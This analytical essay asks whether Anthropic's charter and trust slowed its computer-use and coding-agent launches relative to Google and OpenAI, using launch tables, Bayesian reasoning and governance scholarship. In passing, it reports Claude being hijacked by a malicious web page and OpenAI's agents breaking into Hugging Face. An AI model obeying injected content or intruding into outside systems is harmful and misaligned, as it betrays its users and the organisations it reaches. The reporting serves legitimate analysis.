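At OpenAI, the safety and security committee under Zico Kolter has the power to halt a release, and GPT-6.1 Astra would have been an obvious occasion to use it. The reports attribute the decision to OpenAI and mention internal tests but no order from the committee. The committee may have pressed for the decision privately, or executives may have acted first because they knew the committee could halt the release. The only people with a clearly documented power to stop work are the safety, security and research staff who respond to the monitoring alerts, and they can pause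 an activity but not a product.

There is also no record of a government ordering one of these pauses. Outside organizations such as Hugging Face, METR and Redwood had more visible influence. They could find and publish faults, but OpenAI still decided whether to stop or resume.

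## Does shipping first undercut the structure claim?

Anthropic released a computer-use model before Google or OpenAI did, and it was also the first of the three to open a coding agent to developers in general. The table lists each launch and the lab's legal form at the time. The last column gives the number of days from Anthropic's first release of the same kind of agent to that launch.

| Date | Product | Lab and legal form | First audience | Safeguards published at launch | Lag in days |
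| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 October 2024 | Claude computer use | Anthropic, PBC with a trust | Developers in general | Misuse filters; advice on sandboxes and supervision | 0 |
| 11 December 2024 | Project Mariner | Google, part of a listed company | Trusted testers | Active tab only; approval before purchases | 50 |
| 23 January 2025 | Operator | OpenAI, company under a nonprofit | US subscribers at $200 a month | Approval prompts; injection monitor; measured failure rates | 93 |
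| 11 December 2024 | Jules | Google, part of a listed company | Trusted testers | Work kept in Google's cloud | 75 before Claude Code |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code | Anthropic, PBC with a trust | Anyone with a billed account | Approval before edits and most commands | 0 |
| 16 April 2025 | Codex CLI | OpenAI, company under a nonprofit | Developers | Approval before edits and commands; sandbox in one mode on Macs | 51 |
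| 16 May 2025 | Codex | OpenAI, company under a nonprofit | ChatGPT Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers | Isolated copy of the code; no internet | 81 |
| 25 June 2025 | Gemini CLI | Google, part of a listed company | Anyone with a Google account | Approval before edits and commands; optional sandbox | 121 |

These gaps are short enough that small accidents of scheduling could have changed the order. If Anthropic had held computer use back for two months, Google would have been first, and a similar delay to Claude Code would have put OpenAI first with a terminal agent.

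### What counts as first

The order also depends on who has to have access before a release counts.

| Meaning of "first" | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer use by anyone outside the lab | Anthropic, October 2024 | Google, December 2024 | OpenAI, January 2025 |
| Computer use offered to consumers | OpenAI, January 2025 | Google, May 2025 | Anthropic, August 2025 |
| Browser agent on an ordinary paid plan | OpenAI, July 2025 | Anthropic, December 2025 | Google, January 2026 |
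| Coding agent used by anyone outside the lab | Google, December 2024 | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
| Coding agent open to developers in general | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, May 2025 |

Anthropic was the last of the three to reach consumers. Its Chrome extension reached 1,000 subscribers 214 days after OpenAI's Operator went on sale. On ordinary paid plans, however, Anthropic came 41 days before Google, though 154 days after OpenAI.

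Which meaning of "shipping first" matters depends on the harm. If the concern is that Anthropic sped up a race, the relevant date is the first public demonstration, because rivals and investors can react to a developer beta as easily as to a consumer product. The risk of an agent emptying someone's inbox depends instead on when ordinary people got an agent that could act in their accounts. Anthropic looks hasty by the first standard and cautious by the second, at least until March 2026, when it let Claude operate its subscribers' own Macs.

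### The three versions against the launches

The computer-use releases are evidence against the strong version of the structure claim, that structure makes a lab release risky capabilities later than its rivals. Anthropic had a public benefit charter and a trust, and Google had neither, yet Anthropic released first and gave the widest access of the three labs. Claude Code is weaker evidence against the strong version, because programmers could already use similar agents from other companies.

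The strong version becomes the weak one if its defenders reply that computer use was not risky in October 2024, when Claude failed at most desktop tasks. They would then be claiming only that structure restrains a lab once a capability is dangerous enough.

A better reply is that Anthropic's structure made it release later than it otherwise would have. An ordinary start-up with the same model might have released computer use in the summer of 2024. Launch dates cannot test this, because nobody can observe what that start-up would have done. The claim is also more modest than what Anthropic's early supporters believed, which was that Anthropic would stay behind other labs.

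The middle version, in which a lab may go first but with narrower access, better testing and fuller disclosure, fits only some products. For computer use, Anthropic did well only on testing, since it let two governments examine the model. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* also mentions that in-house and independent testers attacked the model with images as well as text. But access was open, and Anthropic left the sandbox and the confirmation prompts to its customers. Claude Code's default settings were about as cautious as its rivals', and it had no built-in sandbox at first. The Chrome extension fits the middle version much better, because Anthropic started with a small pilot and published injection rates.

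Anyone judging the claim risks choosing the measure after seeing the result. A defender can cite government testing in 2024, disclosure in 2025 and restricted access to Mythos Preview in 2026, while a critic can cite open access, missing injection rates and the move onto customers' desktops. The middle version can be tested fairly only if someone says beforehand which kind of care counts most. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic itself emphasized testing and safeguards against catastrophe, and on that measure it did as it said.

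In the weak version of the claim, corporate structure matters only at catastrophic-risk thresholds, so the claim implies nothing about when Anthropic should release an agent that cannot help anyone build a weapon. None of the launches in the first table contradicts it. The ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4 support it slightly, but OpenAI, which had a different legal form, took a similar precaution eight weeks later.

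### How far the order should change anyone's mind

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much weight the order can bear. Suppose someone gives the strong version a 50% chance of being true before hearing about computer use, and gives the other 50% to the view that structure has no effect on timing. If structure has no effect and the three labs are equally likely to lead, Anthropic goes first with probability 1/3. Suppose the strong version makes that probability 0.1, since even a restrained lab will sometimes find that its rivals are slower. Bayes' rule then gives the strong version a new probability of

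0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1/3) ≈ 0.23.

The fall from 50% to 23% is substantial but not decisive, and it depends on the assumed probability of 0.1. If Anthropic's probability of going first under the strong version were 0.2, the result would be 38%. Under the weak version the probability is 1/3, the same as if structure had no effect, so the launch gives people who already held that version no reason to become more or less confident in it.

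The Claude Code launch is probably not independent evidence against the structure claim. The same executives released computer use and Claude Code within four months, to much the same developers. Whatever led them to release computer use early, whether a judgment that the stakes were low or a wish for revenue, probably applied to Claude Code as well. Multiplying the even starting odds by the ratio of the two probabilities (0.1 to 1/3, or 0.3) once for each launch would give odds of 0.09 to 1, or a probability of about 8%, but that calculation assumes the launches were independent.

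So once Anthropic has gone first with computer use, it is more likely under both views to go first again. If the probability of going first again is 0.5 without any effect of structure and 0.4 under the strong version, the second ratio is 0.8. The odds become 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24 to 1, which is a probability of 19%. Claude Code therefore lowers the estimate by four points instead of fifteen.

Anyone who counts Claude Code should also count the consumer browser agents, where Anthropic came last. If last place is 60% likely under the strong version and one in three by chance, the likelihood ratio is 1.8, which brings the 19% back up to about 30%. That is probably too high, because this launch isn't independent of the others either. With so few launches, the choice of which ones to include can change the answer a good deal.

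### The case made by critics and defenders

Critics of Anthropic say that it encouraged people to expect restraint while that helped it raise money and recruit, then dropped the restraint once it had a product that could lead. Two people remembered Amodei describing a policy of staying behind the frontier, and one critic reports that an executive at another early investor had the same impression. In these critics' view, Anthropic began abandoning that restraint with Claude 3 and continued with computer use.

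They can also point to a written commitment. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the next tier of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had not publicly done so when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. That is accurate, but it means Anthropic released itself from the promise by rewriting the policy that contained it.

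Critics also complain that the trust has had no visible effect on releases. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) relays interviews from The Verge in which a former employee doubted that the trust had "any meaningful power". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, said the trustees had no authority over day-to-day decisions. Tangermann writes that the trust can technically override the company on a model release, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the powers in the prospectus extend only to electing and removing directors.

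The timing helps Anthropic a little. When it released computer use, the trustees had chosen only one director, so the launch tested an unfinished structure. But they already had a schedule for adding others, and *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that fundraising could bring those appointments forward. By April 2026 the trust had appointed four of the seven directors. One of them was Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister. Anthropic had also selected the original trustees, who then chose their successors, so this majority is a weak outside check on the founders.

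Defenders of Anthropic point out that it did not break a formal promise by releasing computer use. A week before the launch, Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, while describing the new version of the policy as "more flexible". In line with the policy, Anthropic tested the upgraded model for catastrophic risk, found it well below the thresholds and released it.

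They also argue that Anthropic has more influence at the frontier than it would have behind it. In a September 2026 essay quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Amodei wrote that the company wanted to show "it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". Other labs copied the RSP, which is some evidence of influence, but they did so before computer use came out. Google and OpenAI built approval prompts into Mariner and Operator, while Anthropic had only recommended them, so it is hard to find a safeguard in either agent that the two companies needed Anthropic's launch to discover.

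Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, defends the company more directly. He told the New York Times, in an article that The Irish Times republished as *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), that the company will choose safety over making money. He considered its governance a crucial asset, but few of the investment managers who called him before the listing asked about it.

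Underwood and the former employee who dismissed the trust could both be right. Anthropic's founders may well give up money for safety when they think the danger is real, as they apparently did with Mythos Preview, and the trust may have had nothing to do with it. That would reflect well on the founders, but it wouldn't support the structure claim.

### Did early release do what Anthropic said it would?

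Anthropic argued that it was better to introduce computer use and start working on the safety problems while its models needed only ASL-2 safeguards. The record since October 2024 provides a partial test of that argument.

Anthropic hoped to learn from the first deployments and encouraged developers to begin with low-risk tasks. Soon after the launch, it did learn from an outsider, Johann Rehberger, who hijacked Claude with a malicious web page. But its documentation had already warned that such attacks were possible.

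The later improvements came largely from work a lab can do without a general release. Anthropic used an automated attacker and then professional testers, and OpenAI collected attacks from testers before Operator's launch. Anthropic may have learned a great deal from developers that it hasn't made public, but the published evidence suggests it would have learned most of the same lessons about prompt injection from a closed pilot in October 2024.

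Anthropic learned more about how criminals use its agents by deploying them. It built a new classifier after discovering that a criminal had used Claude Code for data theft and extortion. Internal testers might not have predicted how the criminal would combine the agent's skills or use it to set extortion demands. But Anthropic learned this through harm to people who had not been asked to accept the risk.

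The early release probably did little to speed up Google's and OpenAI's first browser agents, since both were already far along. The case that Claude Code sped up its rivals is stronger. A terminal agent needs much less new engineering than a hosted browser, and OpenAI released its version only 51 days later, with Google following ten weeks after that. By then, Claude Code's revenue alone would have given any competitor a reason to hurry.

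Some critics distrust any claim that a capability was coming anyway, and cite GPT-3. Several of Anthropic's future founders scaled up that model at OpenAI, partly because they believed somebody else would if they didn't. One critic argues that Google's executives refused to spend heavily on language models until ChatGPT alarmed them, so by acting on their belief, the founders helped create the race they had assumed. This argument has some force for 2020 but much less for October 2024, when journalists were already reporting on Google's and OpenAI's agents.

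The point of starting early was for Anthropic to become more careful as its models became more dangerous, and in some respects it did. It added ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 before it was sure they were needed, limited the Chrome pilot, and kept Mythos Preview from the public. By 2026 its newest safeguards stopped every browser attack in one demanding test.

But Anthropic also relaxed the conditions its agents worked under. It moved Claude from the isolated machines it had recommended in 2024 onto subscribers' ordinary desktops, and by late 2026 it had made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Better safeguards justify some of this, because by then Claude could resist attacks that would have fooled it in 2024.

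In February 2026, when its models were approaching the capabilities it had worried about, Anthropic loosened its most important rule for the worst risks by giving up its general duty to delay a model without adequate safeguards. This counts against the early-release argument, which assumed that Anthropic would tighten its rules as the risks grew, although the company did strengthen many of its technical defences.

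### Whether a charter or a trust can bind a company

Legal scholars doubt that public benefit status does much by itself. Directors of a public benefit corporation owe no enforceable duty to the public they are supposed to benefit. Fried and Reiter cite Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, law professors who are sceptical that this status can shift directors away from maximizing shareholder value. Anthropic's charter, unlike OpenAI's, gives directors no instructions on how to weigh humanity's interests against those of shareholders.

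The PBC form can still protect directors who want to refuse money. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. An ordinary board that distrusted Musk would have found it very hard to turn down such a high offer, but directors of a PBC could have weighed other considerations. Anthropic's board could equally use this freedom to release an agent early, on the ground that humanity gains from better software.

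The few listed PBCs offer little precedent. Companies such as the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade are far smaller, and they rarely have to weigh profit against risks to humanity. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in the same article that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

A trust that appoints directors is a stronger device than a charter. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) present Anthropic's trust as a novel attempt to use corporate governance to make AI development safe. Their enthusiasm is unsurprising, since they advised the company on the trust.

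Fried and Reiter are much less hopeful. They study "self-appointed mission guardians", who are not chosen by investors but can sacrifice investors' profits for a company's mission. They have found only three companies that combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors and a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most critics expect guardians to do too little to protect the mission, because founders, investors and employees with shares all push for growth. Fried and Reiter agree that this is a danger but think guardians can also do too much, harming both investors and the mission.

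The paper's main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. As a result, in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, although the directors had wanted to end those sales.

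Fried and Reiter use this story to warn investors. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.) The story also shows that a mission board can change what a company does, at least for a time. The Ben & Jerry's directors disagreed openly with the owner and used a specific power they held. Nothing comparable has happened in public at Anthropic.

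Fried and Reiter see the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023 as a second case. OpenAI may have ended up less safe, because safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. This reading assumes that the directors acted partly out of concern for safety. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns. Whatever the directors' motives, the employees defeated a board that was acting within its legal rights.

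Some older trusts and foundations have controlled large companies without such trouble. The Hershey Trust controls Hershey, and a foundation appoints most of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. But these trusts and foundations need their companies' profits to fund their charitable work, so they want much the same thing as other shareholders. Their stability does not show that a trust can make a company give up profit. Bosch and Patagonia come closer to being run purely for a mission, but neither has to satisfy outside investors.

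Anthropic's founders allowed for a conflict by including what Fried and Reiter call a kill switch. Before the listing, a large enough majority of shareholders could end the trust and remove its directors. Fried and Reiter think this makes a disaster like the one at Ben & Jerry's less likely, but concede that it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. The trust's four directors were also limited because some board decisions could require either a particular investor-elected director's approval or 61% of the board, and four of seven directors make up only 57%. The agreement listing those decisions was private.

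The listing changed who can dissolve the trust. According to NPR, doing so now takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights, so any one founder can stop investors from removing the trustees. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School still thinks the founders and employees could ally to neutralize the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests. Fried told the New York Times that the autumn's changes had "watered down" the trust without fundamentally altering the company's governance, as The Irish Times reported. A board committee that the founders control can now help overrule one of the trust's four appointments.

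The people best placed to strip the trust of its power are therefore the managers whose releases the trustees might want to stop, and employees who hold shares. NPR reported that the employees' combined holdings were worth an estimated $232 billion. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how much pressure employees can exert even without a formal vote.

Even a trust that worked perfectly at Anthropic might not protect the public much. Fried and Reiter argue that if only one or two companies have guardians, the others will do whatever those companies give up. Anthropic made almost the same argument when it dropped its duty to pause. If the argument is correct, Anthropic's structure could restrain it and other companies could still release the same agents a few weeks later, as the short lags between the launches suggest.

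### Other reasons for the order

Anthropic's customers may explain its early releases better than its legal form does. The company earned most of its revenue from businesses and developers, so an experimental feature for programmers suited its business. The feature also cost little to launch, because customers supplied the computers. OpenAI had a huge consumer business and built its first agent for subscribers. This difference also explains why Anthropic was the last of the three to release browser agents for consumers.

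Amodei denies that safety and sales conflict. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) recounts that he told Fortune companies want models they can understand and control. He may be right about many of them, but then Anthropic's careful conduct is also good business, and an observer cannot credit the trust with it. Only decisions that cost money can show whether structure matters, and Anthropic's prospectus suggests that restraint will become expensive. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core plan is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic will lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

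OpenAI may have waited partly because it feared the public's reaction. Wojciech Zaremba said the public would have punished OpenAI for a release like Anthropic's. If he is right, Anthropic's reputation for caution made it easier for the company to take risks. That would be a problem for the structure claim, because the PBC charter and the trust helped to build that reputation.

Google has not given a comparable explanation, so we can only infer its motives. It had more to lose than either start-up if an agent went wrong in Chrome, which billions of people use. In November 2024 the US Justice Department was also asking a court to make Google sell Chrome, after winning an antitrust case over its search business. These are good reasons to begin with trusted testers, and they would apply to a company without a mission or a trust. In this case an ordinary listed company was the most restrictive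 of the three, perhaps because it was large, rich and already in court.

Being listed can also press a company to release sooner. Tallarita told NPR that if Anthropic now makes a safety decision that hurts its profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to pressure the company. Google could be patient with Mariner because it had income from search advertising, but Anthropic has no such second business to support it while it delays an agent.

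We cannot separate these explanations by comparing only three labs. In October 2024, Anthropic was the only one of the three that had a mission trust, was run by Amodei, or depended mainly on developers. Any difference between its conduct and Google's could come from any of these, or from having the right model ready that month. To separate them, we would need to compare several labs with the same customers and similar leaders but different legal forms, and no such group exists.

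Comparing each lab with its own past is a little more informative. OpenAI became a PBC in late October 2025, a week after releasing its Atlas browser, and kept the same chief executive and much the same business. In the following year it paused training more than once and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But in between, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which would have made almost any company more careful. At Anthropic, the trust went from choosing one director to choosing a majority of the board, and in the first months of 2026 the company loosened its policy and withheld its best model.

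A recorded disagreement would be much better evidence than another launch date. If directors appointed by the trust had stopped an agent that Amodei wanted to release, or had tried and failed, outsiders could see whether the structure can restrain the company. Such a dispute may already have happened in private. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well these companies are governed because the law does not require them to publish much about it.
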